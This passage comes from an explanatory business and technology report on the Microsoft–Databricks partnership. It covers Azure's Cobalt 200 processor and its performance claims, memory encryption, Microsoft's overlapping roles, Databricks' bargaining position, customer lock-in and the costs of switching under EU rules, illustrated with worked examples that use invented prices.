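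One reason to do this is that a cloud company knows what its customers run. Bilgin and Stemen (2025) write in *Announcing Cobalt 200* that standard speed tests concentrate on the processor's cores and neglect storage and networks. Microsoft's engineers wrote more than 140 tests based on real use of Azure, then simulated them on 2,800 combinations of core count, cache size, memory speed and other features. They also found that more than 30% of cloud workloads made heavy use of compression, decompression or encryption, so they gave Cobalt 200 separate circuits for these tasks. Azure's SQL database service already uses these circuits. Databricks' tables are usually compressed too, but its software would have to support the circuits to benefit from them.

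Electricity is another reason, because it is a large part of a server's lifetime cost. Each Cobalt 200 core can run at its own speed and voltage, so a lightly used core draws less power. Microsoft presumably also saves the profit margin it would pay Intel or AMD. But it has to pay for the design work, which makes sense only for a company that uses a great many processors.

### Cobalt 100 and Cobalt 200

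| | Cobalt 100 | Cobalt 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm core design | Neoverse N2 | Neoverse V3 |
| Clock speed | 3.4 GHz | 3.2 GHz fixed, or up to 3.6 GHz |
| Memory channels | 12 | 12 |
| Largest machine for rent | 96 virtual processors | 128 virtual processors |
| General availability | October 2024 | November 2026 |
| Azure regions | 32 | 14, with 23 planned by the end of 2026 |

Cobalt 200 has 132 cores, split evenly between two linked chips. Each core has 3 MB of its own cache, a small and very fast store for data in current use, and all the cores share another 192 MB. Each virtual processor is a whole physical core, so customers don't share cores.

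Neowin's *Microsoft announces Azure Cobalt 200, its next-generation ARM CPU* (2025) gives Cobalt 100's clock speed as 3.4 GHz. Cobalt 200's highest clock speed is only about 6% higher, so most of any larger performance improvement must come from other changes, such as cores that do more in each clock cycle and caches that hold more data.

Microsoft had Cobalt 200 servers running in its data centers by November 2025 and opened a preview to customers in June 2026, initially in eight regions. The servers were still in preview in July, when Databricks said it planned to adopt them. When they became generally available in November, Kishan listed Databricks among the customers "already seeing gains on real workloads", so Databricks has at least begun to try them.

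Moving workloads from Cobalt 100 to Cobalt 200 should be easy, because Microsoft promises full compatibility. Moving from Intel or AMD processors can take more work, because they use a different instruction set from Cobalt's Arm design. Common programming languages have Arm versions, but a program that depends on an old component built only for Intel will need a replacement for that component.

### What memory encryption protects

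The companies also say that Cobalt 200 encrypts memory by default. It encrypts a running program's data on its way to the memory chips outside the processor and decrypts it on the way back. A thief who pulled a memory module out of a server, or tapped its connection to the processor, would get unreadable data. Bilgin and Stemen say the effect on speed is negligible.

The encryption doesn't stop a program that has permission to read the data. If the chain mistakenly gives the flour agent access to the payroll, the processor will decrypt the payroll for it. It will also decrypt data for an intruder with a stolen password. Files on disk and data traveling over a network need their own encryption.

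A bank might worry more about the cloud provider's own software. Each Azure server runs a hypervisor, the program that divides it into virtual machines, and memory encryption alone does not stop the hypervisor from reading their data. Cobalt 200 also has Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which can isolate a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor and the server's operating system. The July release mentions only the encryption, so a bank that needs this isolation would have to ask whether Azure Databricks supports it on these machines.

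### Where "up to 50%" comes from

The 50% figure began as a design goal. Bilgin and Stemen then reported a gain of "over 50%" relative to Cobalt 100, in an account of the simulations Microsoft used to choose the design. When the preview opened, Microsoft advertised up to 50% better CPU performance than Cobalt 100 machines, depending on the workload, and listed results for several kinds of work. It published a partly different list in November, which Spcnet.it reproduces.

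| Type of work | Gain over Cobalt 100, June 2026 | Gain over Cobalt 100, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | Up to 135% | Up to 90% |
| Caching | Up to 80% | Not listed |
| Encrypted communication | Up to 45% | Not listed |
| Web serving | Up to 40% | Up to 50% |
| Java programs | Not listed | Up to 60% |
| Tools used by AI agents | Not listed | Up to 50% |

"Up to 50%" is best read as a round number for a processor that is clearly faster, by an amount that depends on the job. It is not a maximum, because databases, caching and Java all exceed it, nor an average, because every number in the table is a best case. The best database result fell from 135% to 90% in five months, perhaps because Microsoft changed the test.

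Microsoft ran the tests itself, and Spcnet.it advises readers to treat the results as a guide to the trend. Customers' reports are somewhat more useful. The travel technology company Amadeus says the throughput of its flight searches, the amount of work done in a given time, rose by more than 30%.

Arm has also published tests, but they compare Cobalt 200 virtual machines with Azure machines that use recent AMD processors. In *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud*, Nori (2026) reports 56% better web serving performance and up to 139% better performance on the MySQL database. These results are relevant to customers considering a move from AMD, but they are little help in estimating what Databricks would gain, because it already uses Cobalt 100. Arm also has an obvious interest in the outcome.

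Microsoft also used an "up to 50%" figure for Cobalt 100 in 2024, but that figure referred to price-performance, the amount of work per dollar, compared with earlier machines. The newer claim is about speed alone, so a high enough price could cancel the benefit.

### Tests of Databricks jobs

None of these results comes from a Databricks job. Databricks has let customers choose Cobalt 100 for some scheduled jobs since 2024, and Cummiskey, in *Announcing Azure Cobalt 100 VMs*, promises them faster queries and lower costs. But Cummiskey cites Microsoft's general figures and doesn't time a job on Azure Databricks. Kishan gives no number for Databricks' gains on Cobalt 200.

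The testing firm Principled Technologies timed Databricks queries on a 10-terabyte dataset. Microsoft reported in its July 2026 blog post that Azure Databricks finished one series of queries in up to 21.1% less time than Databricks on Amazon's cloud. Databricks' automatic adjustment of the number of machines was turned off for that comparison. The post doesn't name the processors or mention Cobalt, so the result can't support the 50% claim.

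Databricks jobs could gain less than the headline figure because they read so much data. Cobalt 200 improves storage and networking much less than computing. Microsoft lists up to 10% more throughput from remote storage and 15% more network bandwidth. A job that spends most of its time waiting for files will speed up by an amount closer to those numbers.

The chain could answer the question for its own work by running the same nightly job several times on each generation. It should first set Cobalt 200 to its fixed clock speed, because the variable setting can be up to 12% faster but would make the results differ more from run to run.

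### What a faster job saves

A 50% increase in performance cuts the time a job takes by a third, not by half. The machine does 1.5 times as much work per minute, so a 60-minute job takes 60 / 1.5 = 40 minutes.

That is the result if the processor is the only limit. Suppose the job spends 40 minutes computing and 20 minutes waiting for storage, and storage becomes 10% faster:

40 / 1.5 + 20 / 1.1 = 26.7 + 18.2, or about 45 minutes

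The chain would then save a quarter of the time.

The saving depends on the price of the new machines. If they cost the same per hour as the old ones, the machine charge for the simpler job falls by a third. If they cost 20% more, it falls by a fifth (2/3 × 1.2 = 0.8). If they cost 50% more, the charge stays the same, although the job still finishes sooner.

Azure Databricks customers also pay for software, in units whose number Microsoft ties to the size and type of machine. If a new machine uses the same number of units per hour, the software charge falls along with the running time. If it uses 50% more because it does more work, the software charge doesn't fall at all. For the chain's three-hour job at the invented prices used earlier, $15 for machines and $18 for software, a 50% faster processor would have these effects:

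| | Machines | Software | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machines | $15 | $18 | $33 | |
| Same hourly price, same software rate | $10 | $12 | $22 | 33% |
| Machines cost 20% more, same software rate | $12 | $12 | $24 | 27% |
| Same hourly price, software rate 50% higher | $10 | $18 | $28 | 15% |
| Machines cost 20% more, software rate 50% higher | $12 | $18 | $30 | 9% |

The same processor could therefore cut the chain's bill by a third or by less than a tenth. Before switching, the chain should check the machine's price and software rate, which are easy to look up and matter as much as speed.

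With serverless computing, the chain can't make this choice because the service selects the machines. The chain would benefit only if its queries finished sooner or the service lowered its prices.

Cheaper computing would reduce Databricks' costs more directly than its customers' costs, because Databricks presumably does not pay the retail price for its own software. It also has good reason to want the savings, because its margins are under pressure. Ghodsi linked that pressure in June 2026 to the computing that agents need, according to 智东西's *千亿美元估值AI独角兽营收创新高！ARR暴涨80%，AI产品年入115亿* (2026). If $60 of every $100 Databricks spent on computing went to AI models and $40 to ordinary machines, Cobalt could reduce only the $40. Cutting that by a third would save about $13.

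### Databricks as its own customer

Databricks also promised to run more of its core operations on Azure Databricks. The software industry calls a company's use of its own product "dogfooding", and a company that does it sometimes calls itself "Customer Zero". Databricks already used that name in an online event, "Databricks on Databricks", and promised that the event would show customers how to cut their data costs by more than half. Microsoft also uses its own processors. *Designing Azure silicon on Azure silicon* (Bilgin and Goldenberg, 2026) describes how Cobalt 200 machines speed up the design of new chips.

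Databricks' use of Azure Databricks for its own work can provide good evidence of the service's reliability. If Databricks uses it to close its books every month, a long outage would delay its own finance department. Large internal jobs also put the system under loads that are hard to reproduce in a test.

Using its own product can also help a company find faults sooner. Suppose an update makes some queries leave out the last day of the month. Databricks' finance staff might notice within days and tell the engineers responsible, while a customer's complaint would have to go through Microsoft's support first. But Databricks would not find faults in the connections to Azure storage or Microsoft's sign-in service if it did the same work on Amazon's cloud.

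However, internal use tests only the features that a company's own staff need. Databricks' accountants may never open a Power BI report based on OneLake data, so they would not find a wrong total in one.

Databricks' experience also cannot show whether the service is worth the money for another customer. The grocery chain has scanned invoices and till records from 300 shops, and perhaps a few analysts to look after them. Databricks employs the people who wrote the software and can ask them to fix it. It also has a commercial reason to keep using the service despite problems that might make an ordinary customer leave.

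Figures would make the example more useful to buyers. Microsoft has published some for Teams, which needed 35% fewer processor cores for audio and video processing after moving to Cobalt 100, according to Bilgin and Stemen. Databricks could support Althoff's phrase "proven at enterprise scale" by reporting how many jobs it runs on Azure Databricks, how often they fail and what they cost compared with its previous setup.

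The July release does not say where the work due to move ran previously, and the "Customer Zero" event doesn't name a cloud either. Databricks' earliest internal work on the platform probably ran on Amazon's cloud, the only one that offered the platform before Azure did, though the setup may have changed since.

If Databricks is now moving core operations from Amazon's cloud, it would have to do the same work as any customer who switches, such as copying data, rebuilding connections and checking that the new reports match the old ones. An account of how long that took and what broke would be more useful to those customers than the announcement. If most of the work was already on Azure, Databricks has less to move, but it should have years of reliability records that it could publish.

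## What each side gains and what customers take on

By running more of its own work on Azure, Databricks accepts depending on one supplier for years, as its customers already do. In a long-term cloud commitment, a customer promises to keep using a provider's cloud, often with a minimum payment, and usually gets lower prices or reserved capacity in return. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has such a contract with Microsoft. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that Anthropic must pay at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, almost $7 billion a year, even if it uses less.

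Exclusivity would be a further promise not to buy from anyone else. Anthropic has not made that promise, since it has committed at least $389.9 billion in total to several companies, including Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. Microsoft also owns a stake in Anthropic, so it gains or loses as Anthropic's value changes. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on the stake for the quarter that ended in June.

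The July agreement commits Databricks to Azure without a published minimum. Databricks' multi-year partnership with the AI company OpenAI does have a known minimum, which Sacra's *Databricks* puts at $100 million.

### Microsoft's four roles

Microsoft supplies computing to Databricks, sells Databricks' software, owns shares in the company and competes with it. Databricks pays Microsoft for the Azure services it uses. When Microsoft sells Databricks' software, it collects the customer's whole payment and presumably passes part of the software charge on to Databricks.

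The grocery chain's nightly job shows how selling Databricks and competing with it give Microsoft conflicting incentives. At the invented prices used earlier, the job costs $15 for machines and $18 for software. Suppose Microsoft keeps a fifth of the software charge and the job would cost the same elsewhere.

| Where the chain runs the job | Microsoft receives | Databricks receives |
|---|---|---|
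| Azure Databricks | $18.60 | $14.40 |
| Microsoft Fabric | $33 | $0 |
| Databricks on Amazon's cloud | $0 | $18 |

These amounts are revenue, before either company's costs. By this measure, Microsoft would rather sell Fabric, and Databricks would rather sell on Amazon's cloud unless Microsoft's sales force brings Databricks customers it could not have found alone. But both would rather have the chain use Azure Databricks than lose its business. Fabric competes with Databricks on Azure too, so Sacra understates the rivalry when it describes the two companies as collaborating on one cloud while competing on others.

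Microsoft bought shares in Databricks in February 2026, either adding to an existing stake or taking a new one. Databricks (2026) listed it among the investors who joined at the end of a funding round that sold about $5 billion in shares at a $134 billion valuation. Databricks also arranged to borrow up to about $2 billion more. According to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks closes $7B+ financing round at $134B valuation* (2026), the share sale started at just over $4 billion and grew because JPMorgan Chase put in more money and new investors, including Microsoft, joined.

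Databricks did not say how much Microsoft paid, but Microsoft bought only some of the shares sold in the round, which together came to about 3.7% of the company. A stake that small would not give Microsoft control, and it gives Microsoft only a weak reason to want Databricks to do well. If Microsoft had spent $1 billion and Databricks' value then rose by 10%, Microsoft would gain $100 million, an amount Azure takes in as revenue every few hours.

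### Databricks' bargaining position

Databricks published the following figures with its two funding rounds of 2026. The August figures come from Databricks (2026).

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue, projected from recent sales | Over $5.4 billion | Over $7 billion |
| Growth over the year before | Over 65% | Over 80% |
| Customers spending over $1 million a year | Over 800 | Over 1,000 |
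| Customers spending over $10 million a year | Over 70 | Over 100 |
| Valuation | $134 billion | $190 billion |

Databricks's valuation rose by 42% between February and August, and its projected revenue rose by about 30%. Investors paid roughly 25 times revenue in February and 27 times in August, so most of the increase in valuation reflects higher sales. About one in ten of the company's million-dollar customers spends more than $10 million. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks raises $5B more after annualized revenue tops $7B* (2026) puts that share at a fifth, which doesn't match the company's own counts.

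The July agreement probably had little effect on Databricks' valuation. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks raising new funding at $188B valuation* (2026) appeared on July 17, six days before the announcement, and Quartz, citing Reuters, wrote that Databricks had settled the funding terms the week before the agreement. The agreement could have affected the price only if investors knew about it in advance. The round raised $5 billion and closed on August 13, and Databricks did not list Microsoft among the investors.

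By November, Databricks was in early talks to raise money at a $225 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Databricks valuation talks hit $225bn, nearly 20% above August*). Ghodsi says the company will eventually go public, but that a listing would be a distraction while AI is so volatile. A Databricks prospectus might help outsiders judge the Microsoft agreement by showing what the company owes each cloud provider, just as Anthropic's commitment came to light in its own prospectus.

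Databricks' other strength is that it can also sell its platform on Amazon's and Google's clouds. As with Microsoft, it needs their machines and competes with their data products. Amazon's competing products include Redshift, for database queries, and SageMaker, for building AI models. Sacra considers Google the most cooperative of the three because it has worked with Databricks to make Gemini models available inside the platform.

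According to Sacra, a cloud provider could hurt Databricks by raising prices, restricting technical access or improving its own competing products. It can also offer a customer one discount covering storage, machines and its own data platform, which Databricks can't match alone. The removal of the Power BI option in April was a small example of restricted access.

Databricks could steer new customers to Google if Microsoft treated it badly. Google's cloud revenue grew 82% in the quarter to June, nearly twice as fast as Azure's, according to the investor Tunguz. Databricks could not easily move its existing Azure customers to Google, because their contracts are with Microsoft.

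### What Microsoft gets

Azure brought in $33.2 billion in the quarter ending in September 2026, 48% more than a year earlier. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, notes that Microsoft had never reported Azure's quarterly revenue before. If Databricks spent all its revenue on Azure, it would account for about 5% of Azure's sales.

The agreement would also be a very small part of Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* puts the backlog at $677 billion at the end of September, $1 billion less than in June. If Databricks had committed $7 billion, a generous assumption, that would be about 1% of the total.

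OpenAI accounts for much of that total. The backlog rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in the last three months of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*, after OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Without OpenAI, the backlog grew only 25% in the year to June, instead of 84%. Tunguz calculates from these rates that OpenAI contributed about $220 billion of the year's increase, or roughly a third of the whole backlog. The true share is probably higher, because the calculation leaves out what OpenAI had committed to before that year. Tunguz puts it at nearly half, based on a figure of about 45% for the end of 2025.

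Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has dismissed reliance on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity" and described sales to ordinary companies as the work of a decade (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Databricks fits this aim of broader growth well, more because it brings Azure other customers than because of what it buys itself. Thousands of companies use Azure Databricks, and each of them also pays for Azure machines, storage and networking. The partnership is also long by Microsoft's standards, since contracts in the June backlog had an average duration of 2.3 years, weighted by value.

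Microsoft's two other deals that week work differently. In the AMD deal, Microsoft is the customer and gains an alternative to Nvidia's AI systems, though it is also installing Nvidia's newest ones. In the Mistral deal, Microsoft is helping to pay for data centers for Mistral. In return, it can offer Mistral's models to customers, most likely governments and banks, that want to run AI on machines they control or on machines with no outside connection.

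Databricks seems to be the least prominent of these partners in Microsoft's account of its business. Six days after the agreement, Nadella discussed AMD, Mistral and Fabric in his prepared remarks to investors but did not mention Databricks. He said Fabric had more than 40,000 paying customers, up over 60% in a year. That is about twice the number of organizations using Databricks, although customer counts don't show how much each customer spends.

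### Support, integration and bargaining power

The clearest benefit for customers is more assurance that Azure Databricks will be available long enough to justify moving to it. If the grocery chain needs 18 months to move its data and wants to use the service for five years afterward, it has to believe that Microsoft will still sell it in 2033. The agreement makes that more likely, although "into the 2030s" could mean an earlier end date.

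The chain also has less to build. Suppose its engineers would need 60 days, at $600 a day, to connect a separately bought data platform to its sign-in system, Teams and billing. The built-in connections save the chain that $36,000, and Microsoft has to maintain them.

The argument against relying on the service is that customers lose bargaining power. They can negotiate better prices if the supplier believes they might leave, and every connection to Teams or Copilot makes leaving more expensive. A long agreement between the two companies may strengthen this effect, because it encourages customers to build more on the service without guaranteeing them stable prices.

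Lock-in is dependence on a supplier because leaving would be difficult or expensive. Sacra writes that Databricks helps customers avoid lock-in by running on three clouds, but also that moving away from Databricks takes significant engineering work. A customer can therefore leave Azure and keep Databricks, but may still be locked in to Databricks itself.

### What would move, layer by layer

The effort in this table is an estimate for a company like the grocery chain.

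| Layer | Moving to Databricks on another cloud | Moving to a different platform |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Low: copy the files | Low to moderate: copy them and check that the new software handles the format |
| Queries | Low: change file locations and retest | Moderate to high: translate and retest |
| Definitions | Low for metric views, uncertain for what Genie has learned | Moderate to high: convert or rewrite |
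| Permissions | Moderate: recreate rules and reconnect storage | High: redesign them |
| Agents | Moderate: reconnect to Microsoft's products | High: rebuild and retest |
| Staff skills | Low to moderate: cloud administrators retrain | High: analysts and engineers retrain too |

Data is the easiest layer to move because other companies' software can also read Delta Lake tables. The chain can keep the files in its own Azure storage and copy them without Databricks' help. If a serverless workspace manages the storage instead, the chain should export the tables first.

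Most queries use standard SQL, and programs written for Apache Spark can run wherever Spark does. Functions that only Databricks supports, such as MEASURE(), would need rewriting on another platform. Testing that the translated queries still return the same results is the slow part.

Metric views are text, so the chain can save them and load them into Databricks on another cloud. Its DAX formulas can stay in Power BI, which also reads data from other clouds. The snippets that Genie has learned by itself are harder to move because their ranking depends partly on past use, and a new workspace has none. Genie would probably have to start learning again, and might interpret "lost" differently for a while.

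The chain could keep Entra for sign-in on another cloud, but it would have to recreate and test each of its rules about who may see the payroll. A mistake in these rules is worse than a broken query because a shop manager could see too much of the payroll without anyone noticing.

Agents depend on more connections than the other layers do. The flour agent uses a model, a gateway, suppliers' price lists and perhaps Teams. An agent built in Copilot Studio is part of Microsoft's software, so the chain would either keep it there and connect it to the new data source or build a new agent. The products announced in July, including Genie in Teams and Copilot, mostly add to this layer.

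### When leaving would pay

An example with invented prices shows how these layers affect bargaining power. The chain spends $1 million a year on Azure Databricks, stores 100 terabytes of data and has 400 regular queries and data jobs. An engineer costs $600 a day.

| Cost of moving | Databricks on another cloud | A different platform |
|---|---|---|
| Copying data at 5 cents a gigabyte | $5,000 | $5,000 |
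| Adapting and testing queries and jobs | $120,000 (half a day each) | $480,000 (two days each) |
| Definitions, permissions, agents and training | $75,000 | $315,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $800,000 |

The chain would pay $3 million over three years if it stayed. If Azure's price rose by more than about 7% ($200,000 / $3 million) and the price of the same service on Amazon's cloud did not rise, moving there would save money within three years. Leaving Databricks altogether would save money only if the price rose by more than about 27%.

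Competition among the three clouds limits what Microsoft can charge, but it restrains Databricks much less. If Databricks raised its software price on every cloud, customers couldn't avoid the increase by moving to Amazon's. Customers who worry most about lock-in to Azure may have more reason to worry about depending on Databricks.

The chain can keep both numbers down by storing its definitions and permission rules as text files outside Databricks and running a few jobs on another cloud once a year to see what breaks. This would take a few days' work, and the chain could show Microsoft the results when negotiating its next contract.

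### Switching rules in Europe and Britain

Since September 12, 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given cloud customers a legal right to switch providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice and must normally complete the switch within 30 days after that, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. It must also let customers take their data in a common, machine-readable format. These duties should apply to Microsoft as the provider of Azure Databricks.

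The Act at first limited switching charges to the provider's own costs, and it bans them entirely from January 12, 2027. It still allows penalties for ending a contract early, so a chain that had committed to spend $10 million on Azure could owe money if it left. Providers may also keep charging for data transfers, at cost, when a customer uses two clouds side by side. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter duties for some older contracts, mainly those for custom-made services. Azure Databricks is a standard product, so it is unlikely to count as custom-made.

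In the example, the ban would save the chain at most the $5,000 for copying data. For services beyond basic machines and storage, the Act requires open interfaces but doesn't require that a customer's work run the same way elsewhere, so the chain would still have to pay its engineers to adapt 400 queries and jobs.

Britain has gone less far. In July 2025, an inquiry by its Competition and Markets Authority recommended that the authority investigate whether to give Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the authority impose binding rules on each company. The recommendation gave customers no new right to switch.

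### The evidence from customers

In July, Microsoft and Databricks said that Unilever, Electrolux, the Cincinnati Reds and two banks, Bradesco of Brazil and SMBC of Japan, run "critical workloads" on Azure Databricks. The list shows that large and heavily regulated companies trust the service, but Microsoft and Databricks gave no results for any of these customers, so it is unclear whether the service saved them money. Microsoft and Databricks also had a strong incentive to choose satisfied customers.

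Microsoft supports its claim of "proven business value" with a study of Azure Databricks' value to customers, which it paid the research firm Forrester to conduct. Allen reports the main results as a 331% return over three years, a net gain of $58.1 million in today's money, and costs recovered in under six months. Forrester calculated these figures for an imaginary company, which it created by combining several customers' accounts.

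The return is the net gain divided by the costs, so the two figures imply costs of about $17.6 million and benefits of about $75.7 million. This makes it possible to test how much the result depends on the benefits:

| Share of the benefits that a company achieves | Net gain | Return |
|---|---|---|
| All | $58.1 million | 331% |
| Half | $20.3 million | About 115% |
| A quarter | $1.4 million | About 8% |

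A company could fall well short of Forrester's estimate and still come out ahead. But benefits such as faster work by analysts are hard to measure, and they have financial value only if the analysts use the saved time productively. The imaginary company's costs are also nearly $6 million a year, far more than the grocery chain would spend. A high return doesn't show that Azure Databricks is a better choice than Fabric or Databricks on another cloud, since either of those might also pay off.

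Customers' spending is better evidence in one respect, because they pay with their own money. In February, Databricks reported a net retention rate above 140%, meaning that for every $100 existing customers had spent a year earlier, they were now spending more than $140. The number of million-dollar customers then grew by about a quarter in six months. These figures cover all three clouds, so they don't show how Azure Databricks did on its own.

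Rising spending is also hard to interpret. The grocery chain might double its use of Databricks because better forecasts of flour sales save it money. It might also do so because its agents repeat the same queries, or because it has built so much on the platform that every new project has to run there.
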